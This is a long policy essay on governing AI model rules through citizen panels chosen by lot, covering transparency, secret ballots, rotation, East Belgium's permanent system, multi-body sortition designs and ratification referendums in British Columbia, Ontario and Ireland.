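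Some people drop out even after a perfect draw. Assos and colleagues studied 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada and found higher dropout rates among young people, members of racial minorities, Indigenous people, and those with the least education or less permanent housing. If organisers choose the replacements freely, they regain the discretion they gave up by using a lottery. They should therefore select the reserves by a published rule before anyone drops out, and report every substitution.

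### What the members heard

Opening the evidence is comparatively easy, since most witnesses are professionals used to speaking in public. Organisers can publish the briefing papers, the recordings of witnesses, and members' questions with the answers. They should also list the speakers they turned down, because evidence is often biased by what it leaves out. A consumer group might notice that the persuasion panel had heard three of the company's engineers but nobody who had lost money to a swindler.

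The group can act on that only if it finds out before the panel votes. Publishing during the process also lets lobbyists see which arguments members have received well, so they know what to rebut. That is tolerable if they send their rebuttals to the organisers, who publish them too, rather than to members' homes.

Some witnesses need protection. A fraud victim may agree to speak only if nobody records her face, and an engineer may say less about the model's faults if his employer will watch the recording. The organisers could take such evidence in private, publish a summary that the witness has approved, and explain why the session was closed.

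### For and against an audience

The main argument for opening the discussion is that people behave better when others are listening. Vandamme draws on the political theorist Jon Elster for the idea that the norm against open selfishness in a public role has a civilizing effect. A member who owns an advertising agency can't easily say that she wants looser rules because they would make her richer, so she has to argue that they would be good for users.

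Each panel member already has an audience of 99 others, so a wider audience would add most when the whole panel shares a blind spot. For example, a hundred British members might all agree on a rule that suits Britain but insults users in Nigeria.

Secrecy can also tempt experts to approve a change they should reject, because approving it makes them look competent. *Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) models a committee of three experts who must choose between a change and the status quo. Each is either competent or guessing, and they want the public to think them competent. They start out sceptical, so they should adopt the change only if all three independently come to favour it. The public sees the decision but not the discussion. If half of all such experts are competent, the model's formulas imply that adopting the change raises the public's estimate that a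 given member is competent from 50% to 64%, because the public infers that all three agreed. Keeping the status quo lowers it to 46%. When only two members favour the change, the committee is therefore tempted to adopt it anyway and hide the disagreement.

Vandamme describes two trade-offs that count against holding panels in public. One is between accountability and independence, because members whom the public can watch and identify are easier to pressure or capture than anonymous ones. For example, an advertising firm that followed a live stream of the persuasion panel would know by the second evening which members were undecided.

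The other trade-off is between accountability and inclusion. Some people who fear public speaking would refuse to join a panel that broadcast its meetings, and others would join but say little. The woman whose father lost his house to a man he met online might tell nine people around a table about it, but not if the meeting were broadcast.

Cameras also encourage posturing. A member who would admit in private that the party he dislikes has a point about chatbots may not say so while his friends are watching. He may also keep defending his first opinion after he stops believing it, because changing his mind looks weak.

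### What the Federal Reserve's transcripts show

Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, raised a similar objection before Congress in October 1993. He said that members of the committee that sets interest rates tested many ideas on one another and rejected a lot of them. He feared that if they had to worry about their half-formed thoughts becoming public, the record would be "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

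The committee has 19 members, none of them elected by the public, and 12 of them vote at any one time. Staff taped the meetings to help write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were then erased, until most of them learned that typed transcripts had survived. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts and later extended the policy to new ones, with a delay of five years. Researchers can therefore compare what the same people said before and after they knew that the public could read it.

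The transcripts revealed much more disagreement than the votes had. *The FOMC* (Meade, 2005) found an official dissent rate of 7.5%, but a rate of about 30% in the committee's discussions of short-term interest rates. *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) examined 72 meetings between 1989 and 1997 and found that members voiced less dissent from Greenspan's proposals once they expected the transcripts to be published. The 2004 version of the paper reported this decline for both the current interest rate and the committee's leaning on future policy.

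A fall in dissent might also have had other causes, such as a calmer economy. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, used software to measure how members spoke as well as whether they disagreed. They followed the 19 people who were serving when the news broke, for four years on either side of it. To separate the effect of publicity from everything else that changed, they compared members with different amounts of experience, using this equation:

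*y*ᵢₜ = αᵢ + δₜ + η*E*ᵢₜ + φ(*T*ₜ × *E*ᵢₜ) + εᵢₜ

Here *y* is some feature of member *i*'s speech at meeting *t*, such as the number of questions. The term α captures the member's habits, δ captures anything that affected everyone at that meeting, and ε is what remains unexplained. *E* is the member's years of experience at the Fed, and *T* is 1 after the change and 0 before it. The coefficient φ measures how the effect of experience changed once members expected publication. Publicity should affect newcomers most, because they still have to establish their reputations.

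The table shows results for the part of the meeting when members debated what to do. The last column shows how much more a newcomer's speech changed than that of a colleague with 20 more years at the Fed. Both columns are percentages of the average before the change.

| In the policy debate | Average change | Extra change for newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Words | +30% | +17% (not significant) |
| Statements | −16% | −34% |
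| Questions | −29% | −52% |
| Numbers quoted | +45% | +78% |

Members gave longer speeches with more figures and asked each other fewer questions, and newcomers changed more than veterans. The difference between newcomers and veterans is stronger evidence than the average changes, because the Fed began to edit its transcripts lightly after 1993 and may have removed some short interruptions. Such editing could affect the averages but doesn't easily explain why newcomers changed more.

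Newcomers also seemed to prepare better. In the earlier part of the meeting, when members presented their views of the economy, newcomers quoted 48% more figures and covered a wider range of subjects. But in the policy debate, they kept to fewer subjects and used language that the software associated with agreement. The finding about agreement is less secure than the others, because Hansen and colleagues found no significant difference between newcomers and veterans when they used Meade and Stasavage's coding of dissent.

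Publicity thus led to both better preparation and more conformity. To weigh these effects, Hansen and colleagues measured whether the subjects a member raised came up later in other members' speeches. By this measure, newcomers' influence rose, including on Greenspan, and the researchers conclude that better preparation mattered at least as much as conformity. The test is indirect, because people can take up a subject without being persuaded.

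Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, also favour publicity, but for a different reason. They estimated how often committee members recommended the right policy between 1970 and 2008, using a model of what each member knew, wanted and hoped to be known for. Publicity reduced dissent on average but made correct recommendations more likely overall, although it helped in recessions and did harm in booms. The main reason, in their model, is that members suppressed their personal leanings towards high or low rates in order to look competent and unbiased. If that is right, losing some of the dissent did no harm. However, the estimates depend heavily on the model, because nobody can directly observe what a committee member believed.

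Members may also have moved their real debate out of the recorded meetings. Swank and colleagues predict that experts whose discussions will be published will settle matters in an unrecorded meeting beforehand, and they find the Fed's record broadly consistent with this. If some members miss that earlier meeting, the committee decides with less information, and the result is typically worse than if the official meeting had been kept secret. One former governor recalled that the chairman visited each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. But such private talks can't explain all of the change in how members spoke. When Hansen and colleagues left out the governors, who worked in the same buildings as Greenspan, their main results became stronger.

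The Fed's example is less encouraging for citizen panels. The Fed's members had staff to help them prepare and careers that rewarded preparation. A bus driver on the persuasion panel has neither, so publicity would probably do less to improve his arguments, while the fear of looking foolish might silence him just as much. Panel members also need to ask questions, because most start out knowing little about the subject, and questions were what fell most sharply at the Fed.

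The persuasion panel could therefore stream its sessions with witnesses and hold its small-group discussions in private. A note-taker would record the arguments in each group without saying who made them, and the members would check the notes before publication. An independent observer could sit in to make sure the organisers didn't steer anyone. The public would lose the chance to judge individual members, but it would see the arguments in time to respond to them.

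### Secret ballots

John Gastil, who studied the Oregon reviews, and the sociologist Erik Olin Wright have proposed a legislature chosen by lot. Vandamme reports that they recommend its members vote by secret ballot. The assembly as a whole would explain its decisions, but lobbyists and angry neighbours would not know which members to target.

A secret ballot makes votes hard to buy because the buyer can't check whether he got what he paid for. The persuasion rules passed by 71 votes to 29, so an advertiser who wanted to stop them would have needed 21 supporters to switch sides. If votes are public, he can bribe 21 people and pay them after they vote. If votes are secret and half of those who take his money vote as they please, he has to bribe 42. If each person he approaches has a 5% chance of reporting him, his chance of escaping is 0.95²¹, or 34%, with public votes and 0.95⁴², or 12%,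 with secret ones. These numbers are invented, but secrecy raises his costs and his risk whenever some of the people he bribes don't vote as agreed.

Secret voting also makes it harder for an advertising firm to reward members with jobs afterwards, because the firm can't tell who voted in its favour. This works only if the discussion is private too, because a firm that has watched a member argue for looser rules can guess how she voted.

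The votes themselves might become more honest. Meade cites research on the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s, when justices dissented in 9% of official decisions but in 40% of the votes they took privately beforehand. Some may have changed their minds in between, but others presumably joined the majority for the sake of unity. For a panel on values, it matters a good deal whether the real split is 71 to 29 or 55 to 45.

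Keeping individual votes secret does deprive the public of some evidence of corruption. If three members later go to work for the advertising firm, journalists can't look up how they voted. But while voters need a member of parliament's voting record to decide whether to re-elect her, panel members never stand for re-election, so publishing their votes would mainly help people who want to reward or punish them.

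The organisers should still publish the totals, but they need to be careful with anything more detailed. A table of votes by age group would be useful, but if the panel has four members under 20 and all four voted yes, the table reveals how each of them voted.

### Names, secrets and dangerous knowledge

An AI company's panel will produce data that outsiders can use to check its conclusions, as they could with the raw votes and statements from Anthropic's 2023 exercise. But sixty hours of discussion are much more personal than votes on a website. Relatives of the woman in the story about the lost house will still recognize her if her name is removed, so she should be able to have the story shortened or taken out before publication.

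The company doesn't need this kind of protection, because its edits to the panel's text involve no private citizens. It should publish all of its edits, with reasons, before training, while the members can still object.

Whether to publish members' names is a harder question. Somebody has to know them to confirm that the panel's members are the people the lottery selected, and to enforce any ban on working for the company afterwards. An independent auditor could do this, and confirm publicly that the panel was genuine without naming its members. The company should not have the list, since it has the most to gain from befriending the members. Once the panel has finished, members should be free to speak publicly, provided they don't reveal what anyone else said.

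Some of the evidence will be confidential. The persuasion panel, for example, never learned how often the model mistakes an honest plan for a fraud, and the company may well have an estimate that it doesn't want competitors to see. The company could show members the figure under a confidentiality agreement and let them publish a range, such as "between one in ten and one in five". The report should then mark every rule that relies on unpublished evidence. If the company alone decides what is confidential, it can hide whatever embarrasses it, so an outside expert with access to the material should rule on each confidentiality request and publish a list of what the panel withheld and why.

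Dangerous information needs a different limit, because the members themselves may not need to see it. They have to know how easily the model could talk a lonely person into sending money, but they can learn this without reading the messages that worked best. The instructions for carrying out their rule need a similar limit. If the company published the exact signs the model uses to detect a swindle, swindlers would coach their victims to avoid mentioning them. The company can publish the rule and the error rate, while the auditor checks that the list of signs fits the rule.

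Confidentiality should also have an end date. The Fed's five-year delay would be too long here, because an AI company will have replaced its model several times by then. The notes of the persuasion panel's private discussions could stay confidential while members deliberate, when they would be most useful to lobbyists, and be published with the final text, before the company starts training the model on it.

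## Rotation and successor panels

After the persuasion panel publishes its text, its members go home, and nobody can vote them out. Some defenders of sortition see the members' return to ordinary life as a safeguard. Aristotle held that the citizens of a democracy rule and are ruled in turn, which suggests that members will govern well because they will soon live under their own rules. Regularly replacing members, or rotation, also gives outsiders less time to corrupt them and lets a new panel undo a bad decision.

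In *Sortition, Rotation and Mandate* (2018), Owen and Smith argue that lotteries protected Athens from the rich only because the city combined them with rapid rotation. The Council of 500, which prepared business for the citizens' assembly, changed every year, and nobody could serve on it more than twice. Fifty members at a time did its main work for a tenth of the year, with a new chairman each day. Jurors came from a yearly pool of 6,000, and a further lottery assigned them to a courtroom for one day. Anyone planning a bribe had little time and didn't know whom to approach.

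### Living under your own rules

A commenter on *Making Sortition Accountable*, a post on the political lottery blog Equality by Lot, gives a short version of the first argument. The commenter says members have an interest in preventing corruption because they will soon be out of office and will suffer from any they have allowed. Another commenter replies that this fails if office makes members permanently rich, because they then no longer share the public's interests.

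The reply is right about bribery, because the prospect of living under the rules would do little to deter it. If looser advertising rules cost the average chatbot user £20 a year in unneeded purchases, a member who sold her vote would lose £200 over ten years, far less than the £100,000 bribe in the earlier example. The prospect works better against carelessness, because a member gains nothing from a rule that makes the model a nuisance and will have to put up with it herself.

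Even so, the rule has to affect the member who helped set it. A member with no savings will never see the model's arguments about savings, and a British member won't experience the rule as a user in Nigeria does. Members can also switch to another company's chatbot, whereas an Athenian could hardly opt out of Athenian law.

### Short terms and last days

Owen and Smith criticise the legislature that Gastil and Wright propose, whose members would serve for five years, or for two with an option to renew. They expect long-serving members to gain influence and lobbyists to seek them out, with no political party to monitor either group. They would instead have 6,000 citizens serve for one or two years. For each bill, a lottery would choose 150 to 300 of them, who would then sit out the next session.

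This would hinder the advertiser who needed 21 of the persuasion panel's 71 supporters to switch sides. If the organisers drew the 100 members from a pool of 6,000 just before the first meeting, he would have to win over about 1,260 people in the pool to expect 21 of them on the panel.

When a panel meets on a few weekends, the last day is no more dangerous than the first, because members never had an office worth keeping. This weakens the opposing argument that a member about to leave has nothing to lose. In support of that argument, Vandamme adds that most members have no party whose reputation they must protect.

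Members of salaried panels, by contrast, become cheaper to bribe as their terms run out, because they have less pay left to lose. Suppose a member earns £30,000 a year for two years and forfeits the remainder if she is caught taking a bribe. She has £60,000 to lose in her first month and £2,500 in her last. With the earlier example's one-in-five chance of detection, £50,000 in other penalties and £20,000 for her conscience, the bribe needed to tempt her falls from £42,000 to £30,500. This last-day problem is fairly small, because the salary was never much of a deterrent. It matters most if all the terms end together, since every member is then cheapest to bribe just as the panel takes its final vote, and staggered terms avoid this.

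### One adult in 90,000

Few people would ever take a turn. Suppose that adult life lasts 60 years and that a new panel of 100 takes office every two years. An adult then lives through 30 draws. If *N* adults have an equal chance in each draw, the chance of serving at least once is

*P* = 1 − (1 − 100/*N*)³⁰

The table applies this to three populations, which are rounded and assumed to stay constant. The small region is East Belgium, which had 77,185 inhabitants according to *Institutionalising Citizen Deliberation in Parliament* (Niessen and Reuchamps, 2020). The calculation assumes that four-fifths of them are adults. The last column shows the chance of joining Owen and Smith's pool if it changed every year.

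| Population | Adults | Panel of 100, two-year terms | Pool of 6,000, one-year terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Belgium | 62,000 | 1 in 21 | Almost certain |
| United States | 270 million | 1 in 90,000 | 1 in 750 |
| World | 6 billion | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 17,000 |

Owen and Smith report an estimate that roughly a third of Athenian citizens served on the Council at some point. East Belgium could match that for people who want to serve. When it first invited 1,000 residents in 2019, 115 accepted. If the same 11.5% of residents accepted every time, each of them would have a 35% chance of serving, and everyone else would have none. In the United States, counting only the people who would accept raises the chance to just 1 in 10,000 or so. Giving every American a one-in-three chance would take about 36,000 panels of 100 sitting at once.

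In a large country, then, almost nobody gets a turn at ruling. Owen and Smith think that seeing one's peers in power could still change what people take citizenship to mean. That may be so, but people who see their peers rule have not had a turn themselves. A later panel's power to reverse an earlier one is a stronger basis for accountability, because the next panel will be a cross-section of the public even if each person has little chance of joining it.

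### East Belgium's two bodies

East Belgium is Belgium's German-speaking region, and its parliament makes laws on matters such as education and health. In February 2019 the parliament voted unanimously for a permanent system of panels, which Niessen and Reuchamps helped to design. One body chooses the questions and another answers them.

The Citizens' Council has 24 members, drawn by lot from people who have already served on an assembly. Under the 2019 law they sat for 18 months, and a third left every six months. The Council picks a topic, words the question, appoints the moderators and suggests experts. It also supervises the Permanent Secretary, the parliamentary official who runs the system day to day, and tracks what politicians do with the results.

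A separate assembly of 25 to 50 residents, newly chosen by lot each time, writes the recommendations. It aims for consensus, but if it can't reach one, recommendations need a four-fifths majority. Minority opinions go in an annex. The members then meet politicians in public three times, first to present their proposals, then to discuss the official response and, a year later, to hear what has happened. The politicians can reject any recommendation, but they must give reasons.

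In their five-year review, *The Ostbelgien Model*, Velghe, Bottin and colleagues (2025) report that a third of the Council now leaves after each assembly and that parliament has gained a say over topics. They want observers to watch how much control parliament takes over the agenda. The Council has also gained access to politicians. Its members now meet ministers informally and sit in on committee meetings, which the original law didn't provide for. In effect, people from later assemblies press politicians about promises made to earlier ones. The Council itself answers to hardly anyone, and Vandamme doubts that such a system can regulate itself entirely.

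*Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact* reports that parliament adopted 41 recommendations from the first four assemblies, in whole or in modified form. They include seven of the 14 on care, among them a scholarship scheme for trainee nurses. Another 20 came from the housing assembly, which made 45 recommendations according to Mehr Demokratie's *45 ideas on the future of housing*. The totals are respectable for non-binding advice, but admirers of the scheme compiled them. Velghe and colleagues note that early recommendations often overlapped with existing policy, so parliament could presumably adopt some of them without changing much.

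The system is still running. In November 2026, the eighth assembly handed over 13 recommendations on land use, according to *13 Empfehlungen*, a report by the regional broadcaster BRF. A parliamentary committee is due to discuss them in public on 14 December. The Council is already collecting topics for autumn 2027.

### When a new panel disagrees

In East Belgium, an assembly proposed a partial ban on smartphones in schools in 2022, and a later group argued for a total ban, which took effect in 2025, according to Carnegie UK's *The Ostbelgien Model* (2026). Parliament made the decision, so the case shows only that a later group felt free to go further than an earlier one.

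A later panel with real power would be a good forum in Bovens's sense. It could call former members as witnesses, test their reasons against what the model has done since, and change the rule. The former members would lose only some pride. The user who thinks adults have the right to ruin themselves could get the rule she wants.

A new panel might also change the rule by chance. Suppose that 55% of the public would support a rule after hearing the evidence. A simple random draw of 100 people would still have a 13% chance of including fewer than 50 supporters, though quotas reduce this a little. A company that disliked the rule and could convene new panels whenever it wished would have an even chance of getting such a panel within five attempts.

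Requiring 60 votes to overturn a rule would reduce the chance of an accidental reversal to below 1 in 500 if public opinion had not changed. If 65% of the public now opposed the rule, a new panel would still overturn it almost nine times in ten. The drawback is that 41 members could keep a rule that the other 59 oppose.

The company shouldn't control the timetable either. It could call the next panel early when it disliked a rule and delay it for years when it was satisfied. East Belgium's law makes the assemblies compulsory, and Velghe and colleagues credit this with securing the system beyond the next election. A company would have to make a similar commitment in advance, which corresponds to level L4 on the democracy levels scale.

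### Splitting up the work

Rotation means that members leave just as they have learned the subject. Bouricius (2013) argues in *Democracy Through Multi-Body Sortition* that no single body can have both frequent turnover and experience, so he proposes dividing lawmaking among several bodies. The table applies his design to the persuasion rules.

| Body | Members and terms | Task | On persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
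| Agenda Council | Volunteers drawn by lot, for a fixed term | Chooses topics | Decides that persuasion needs rules |
| Interest Panels | About a dozen volunteers each, with no lottery needed | Draft proposals | Fraud victims, psychologists and advertisers write rival drafts |
| Review Panel | About 150 volunteers drawn by lot, for overlapping terms of perhaps three years | Holds hearings and turns the drafts into one bill | Combines the best of the drafts |
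| Policy Jury | At least 400 people drawn by lot, for one bill | Hears both sides and votes in secret, without discussion | Accepts or rejects the rules |
| Rules Council | People drawn by lot, for limited terms | Sets procedures for all the bodies | Decides how the others hear experts |
| Oversight Council | People drawn by lot | Judges the staff | Hears a complaint that a briefing favoured the company |

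The slow-changing bodies can build up knowledge, but a new jury makes the final decision each time. Advertisers can write a draft, and over three years they might win over some of the Review Panel, but their rules would still need the approval of a jury of 400 strangers. Reviewers who know this have a reason to drop anything extreme. Jury service would take a week at most, so many more people could serve. If the United States held 100 such juries a year, an adult's lifetime chance of serving on one would be about 1 in 110.

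Owen and Smith also don't want the body that scrutinises proposals to set the agenda, because members who compete to promote their own topics will form factions. In 2018 they knew of no body chosen by lot that set an agenda effectively. Bouricius thinks the Athenian Council did, and East Belgium's Council has since become a working example, although it chooses only about one topic a year.

To prevent all the bodies from conspiring to enrich themselves, a defender of the design proposes in the discussion on Equality by Lot that no pay rise take effect until everyone who proposed it has left, and that a separate jury approve every change to the rules. An AI company's panels could adopt the same principle, so that a panel could extend the powers of its successors but never its own.

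The weakness is in the final vote. Bouricius says that the traditional idea of accountability "simply doesn't apply" to his jurors, just as nobody expects trial jurors to answer to people of their own race. His jurors don't discuss the bill, so they can't publish joint reasons. The Review Panel could explain the persuasion rules, but the jury might have passed them for quite different reasons, and the cook whose restaurant plan the model attacked would have nobody to question. Asking each juror to add an anonymous sentence of explanation to the ballot would make some of those reasons public.

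The full design is too elaborate for most companies and has not been tested as a whole. Bouricius expects people to borrow parts of it. For example, the persuasion panel could write its rules as before and then submit them to a new jury of 400. Equality by Lot's *Addressing the Limitations of Election and Sortition With Jury-Based Deliberative Democracy* (2025) proposes a similar split, in which elected politicians write the options and large, short-lived juries choose among them.

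### A council that chooses three constitutions

The People's AI Constitution Council, the body of 100 Americans that Frazier proposed in June 2026, would also choose constitutions without drafting them. Its members would spend three months learning about AI before their two-year term, and would then select three constitutions. Candidates could come from AI companies, a few non-profits and university programmes, or any member of the public with 100,000 electronic signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, would analyse the candidates and evaluate models trained on the three the Council selected.

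Frazier expects few companies to refuse to adopt one of the three, because federal contracts would depend on it, and he thinks large firms and other customers would come to prefer the same standard. The Council's choices could therefore reach well beyond the government, although companies could still sell models trained on other principles.

Each Council's constitutions would last for two years, after which the next Council could keep, amend or replace them. Suppose the first Council picks constitutions A, B and C. A lets a model argue once against a risky plan, B lets it argue for as long as the plan stands, and C has it stay silent unless the user asks. A company trains its model on B. Two years later, the second Council reviews B after hearing from hundreds of people. If the Council keeps B, the company doesn't have to do anything. If it amends B so that the model may argue only once,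 the company must retrain its model on the new version or switch to another constitution. If it replaces B, the company must switch.

Offering three constitutions weakens the Council's control over companies, because each company can pick the one that suits it best. A Council that wanted every contractor's model to stop arguing after one attempt would have to put that rule in all three. If companies supplied most of the candidate constitutions, three of them might see their own documents chosen and carry on as before. The signature route is meant to bring in candidates from others, but a company with 100 million American users would need only one in a thousand of them to sign. Bouricius foresaw this kind of problem with petitions and would have his Rules Council adjust the requirements over time.

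The power to amend seems at odds with the rest of Frazier's plan, which spares the first Council the job of drafting but lets later Councils rewrite clauses. Later Councils would need help with drafting, and Frazier has CAISI suggest sample amendments when new capabilities make a constitution inadequate. Members could easily end up approving the agency's text.

Two years is also a long time for 100 people to control access to federal contracts. It is twice the term of the Athenian Council, and companies would know whom to try to influence. If the members' only job is to choose, a larger pool could do most of the learning before a late lottery picks which of them vote. But a two-year term lets members see some results. If choosing took six months and training the models took another six, members would have a year to watch the models in use, and their successors would receive the full record.

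### Who remembers, and who keeps up

Frazier describes one Council following another, so the whole membership would apparently change at once. Nobody on the second Council would remember why the first preferred B. Replacing 50 members a year would preserve some memory, but half of the people reviewing a decision would have helped make it. East Belgium avoids this problem by staggering terms on the Council that runs the process and choosing new members for each assembly. A simpler remedy for the persuasion panel would be to invite two former members, one from each side of the vote, to brief the next panel.

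If members don't pass on what they learned before they rotate out, successor panels will depend on the staff for that knowledge. East Belgium's Permanent Secretary prepares the Council's decisions, drafts its budget and reports to it on what politicians have done. The Council supervises the Secretary, but its members change regularly, and Velghe and colleagues observe that taking part once doesn't always give people the confidence to take charge. Parliament cut its plan from up to three assemblies a year to about one, because following up on several at once was too much work for the staff and the Council.

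Bouricius would let his Oversight Council hire and fire staff. Owen and Smith would draw facilitators by lot for each session, so that no group depended on the same person for long. Both ideas would help, but a panel of beginners may still fail to notice a slanted briefing, and permanent organisers would keep much of their power.

Panels also move slowly. A complete round in East Belgium can take nearly two years, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *The Ostbelgien Model*. The sixth assembly filed its recommendations in November 2024, and the Parliament of the German-speaking Community adopted the final report on them in March 2026, according to its *Ausschuss II*. A company that released a model every three months would release eight during one of Frazier's Councils.

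Most new models wouldn't need new rules. A rule about arguing with people over their savings applies equally well to a cleverer model, though it may matter more if the model argues better. Rules are harder to apply when a model can do something the panel never considered. If the persuasion panel wrote its rules for a chatbot that could only talk, and the next version can make payments from the user's bank account, the rules might not settle whether it may refuse to send the woman's savings to the man she met online.

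Frazier would let CAISI reconvene the Council in such a case. An AI company could instead keep a standing group of 24 former panel members, replaced a third at a time as in East Belgium, to rule on new cases within two weeks. The group would apply the panel's recorded reasons, and its rulings would lapse unless the next full panel confirmed them. On the blocked payment, the recorded reasons conflict. Forty members wanted to protect people who have fallen for a swindle, but the panel refused to let the model argue until the user gives in, because that is pressure, and withholding her money would be even stronger pressure. The group might reasonably let the model delay the payment for a day and explain why, and leave the next panel to decide whether the model may refuse outright.

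## Ratification by wider votes

A successor panel might adopt the rule wanted by the user who thinks adults have the right to ruin themselves, but she would have no more say in its decision than she had in the first panel's. Ratification would give her a vote. The panel would still write the text, and a much larger group would approve or reject it before the company trained a model on it.

The Canadian province of British Columbia used a panel chosen by lot and a referendum to consider changing its voting system. In 2003 its government set up the Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform, with one man and one woman drawn at random from each of 79 districts, two First Nations members and a chair. The assembly spent almost ten months on the question, held 50 public hearings and received 1,603 written submissions. In 2004 its members voted 146 to 7 for the single transferable vote, a system in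 which voters rank the candidates. Their decision only put a question on the ballot for May 2005, although the government promised to introduce legislation if voters approved the change.

### From deciding to proposing

A ratification vote lets the public reject a panel's rules, though it can't remove the panel's members. Most members would mind a rejection after 60 hours of work, so they have a reason to explain their rules clearly and to drop the ones that only they like. Bribing members also becomes less attractive, because millions of voters could still reject the result.

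The vote answers much of Lafont's charge of blind deference, because the public keeps the final decision. But someone who votes yes only because 100 citizens did is still relying on strangers, and experiments by Sloman and colleagues suggest that many people would vote this way.

The panel also chooses what people vote on. The economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal showed in 1978 how much influence that power gives. Suppose that a scale from 0 to 10 measures how hard the model may argue with users, and that each voter prefers whichever rule is closer to her own ideal. The middle voter's ideal is 5. If the rule in force is 2, she will accept any proposal between 2 and 8, because it is closer to 5 than 2 is. A panel that wanted the model to argue hard could propose 7.9 and win. If the rule in force were 4, the panel's proposal would have to be below 6 to win. The further the existing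 rule is from what the middle voter wants, the further from it the panel's proposal can be. If voters reject a proposal for an AI model, the rule that stays in force is usually whatever the company wrote.

### Nine referendums in Canada and Ireland

In 2005, 57.69% of British Columbia's voters approved the panel's proposal, and it won a majority in 77 of the 79 districts. It still failed because the law required 60% of the vote as well as a majority in at least 48 districts, according to Elections BC's *Chief Electoral Officer Announces Results of the Referendum on Electoral Reform* (2005).

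Defenders of such a high threshold usually argue that a narrow majority, which may not last, shouldn't rewrite the rules of elections. FairVote's *BC-STV* quotes Michael Prue, a politician who attacked the same formula in Ontario, as replying that the entire world understands the standard to be 50% plus one. *Ontario's Referendum on Proportional Representation* (Stephenson and Tanguay, 2009) points out that British Columbia's own government won re-election on the day of the referendum with much less than half of the vote.

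The government acknowledged the strong support and arranged a second vote, reasoning that people had not seen how the new system would change their districts. Elections BC's *Statement of Votes* (2010) reports that each side's campaign received $500,000 of public money, every household got maps of both sets of districts, and the ballot asked voters to choose between two named systems, whereas the first had asked for a yes or no. Support fell to 39.09%. The proposal was the same, and the figures don't show the reason for the drop. Voters may have liked it less once they knew more, the opponents' campaign may have worked, or the panel may have lost influence in the more than four years since it disbanded.

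Ontario copied the arrangement in 2007. Its panel of 103 citizens and a chair voted 86 to 16 for a system that combines local representatives with party lists. The public rejected the proposal by almost two to one, and it won a majority in only five districts, all in Toronto.

Ireland has had more success, partly because changing its constitution takes only a simple majority of votes, whatever the turnout. In 2015 voters considered two proposals from a convention of citizens and politicians. The convention had supported same-sex marriage by a large majority, and voters passed it. The convention had supported lowering the minimum age for presidential candidates from 35 to 21 by only 50% to 47%, and voters rejected that by nearly three to one. In 2018 voters followed the main recommendation of a later assembly of 99 citizens and removed the constitution's near-total ban on abortion.

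Another assembly reported on gender equality in 2021. It wanted the constitution to protect families not based on marriage. It also wanted to replace an article about women's duties in the home with an obligation on the state to take reasonable measures to support care at home and in the wider community. The government rewrote both proposals. Its text on families referred to "durable relationships" without defining them, and its text on care covered only care within families, which the state would only have to "strive" to support. Some disability campaigners who wanted the old article gone opposed the new one as too weak. In March 2024 voters rejected both amendments.

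| Referendum | Turnout | In favour | Needed to pass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia 2005, voting system | 58% | 57.7% | 60%, and 48 of 79 districts | Failed |
| Ontario 2007, voting system | 52% | 36.9% | 60%, and 64 of 107 districts | Failed |
| British Columbia 2009, same proposal | 55% | 39.1% | 60%, and 51 of 85 districts | Failed |
| Ireland 2015, same-sex marriage | 61% | 62.1% | Majority | Passed |
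| Ireland 2015, age of presidents | 61% | 26.9% | Majority | Failed |
| Ireland May 2018, abortion | 64% | 66.4% | Majority | Passed |
| Ireland October 2018, blasphemy | 44% | 64.9% | Majority | Passed |
| Ireland 2024, family | 44% | 32.3% | Majority | Failed |
| Ireland 2024, care | 44% | 26.1% | Majority | Failed |

The Ontario turnout figure comes from Surf Wiki's *2007 Ontario electoral reform referendum*. The 2005 British Columbia figure is Surf Wiki's turnout for the provincial election held the same day.

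Irish voters in 2024 never saw the assembly's version on a ballot, so nobody can say whether they rejected the assembly's ideas or the government's wording. An AI company could cause the same confusion if it softened the persuasion panel's rule, lost the vote and announced that the public doesn't want rules on persuasion. The panel should therefore approve the exact wording of the ballot, and any later edit by the company should cancel the vote.

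### Whether voters knew about the panel

A panel can't influence voters who have never heard of it. Political scientists led by Fred Cutler and Richard Johnston interviewed British Columbians during the 2005 campaign and found that people who knew about the panel were more likely to support its proposal. Some of them seem to have trusted it because its members were ordinary people rather than politicians. Knowledge of the panel may not have caused the support, since people who follow public affairs differ from others in many ways.

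British Columbia's government mailed the panel's report to every household. In Ontario, people had to ask for a copy of their own panel's report, and Stephenson and Tanguay describe the referendum as almost an afterthought in that year's election campaign. In their survey of 1,000 Ontarians just after the vote, support for the proposal was 77% among Greens and 69% among New Democrats, whose parties stood to gain seats, but 32% among Liberals and 28% among Progressive Conservatives. People who felt that the government ignored them, whom reformers had hoped to win back, were less likely than others to vote in the referendum.

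In British Columbia's second campaign, a poll two months before the vote found 65% support for the proposal, but only 44% of people knew a referendum was coming. According to Surf Wiki, the Yes campaign published the poll, so the poll may have overstated support. That support was probably shallow as well, given the result in May.

A vote on an AI model's rules would have no parties to guide people. Many users would ask the chatbot how to vote, so it would be advising them on a rule about its own behaviour. A sensible approach, based on the persuasion panel's rule on party politics, would be for the chatbot to set out both sides and quote the panel's statement and the minority view, without recommending either side.

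### Whether a vote makes people accept the result

There is some evidence that people like a decision more if they have voted on it. The economist Benjamin Olken ran an experiment in 49 Indonesian villages that were choosing local projects such as roads and wells. Randomly chosen villages held a vote of all adults, and the others used the normal meetings, which local leaders tended to dominate. Both groups chose similar kinds of projects, but people in the voting villages were far more satisfied with them.

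Turnout seems to matter too. The political scientist Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues asked Norwegians whether their government should follow the result of an imaginary referendum on joining the European Union. People were more likely to say yes when turnout was high, when the majority was clear and when their own side had won.

Neither experiment involved a panel chosen by lot, so they offer only indirect evidence of what ratification would add to one. Their results are consistent with Már and Gastil's survey, in which more Americans distrusted than trusted panels to decide on the public's behalf. But Olken's villagers were voting on things they would walk past every day, and a chatbot user who clicks "approve" on a page of rules may feel much less involved. If Arnesen's Norwegians are typical, a vote that hardly anybody notices may persuade few people to accept a rule they dislike.

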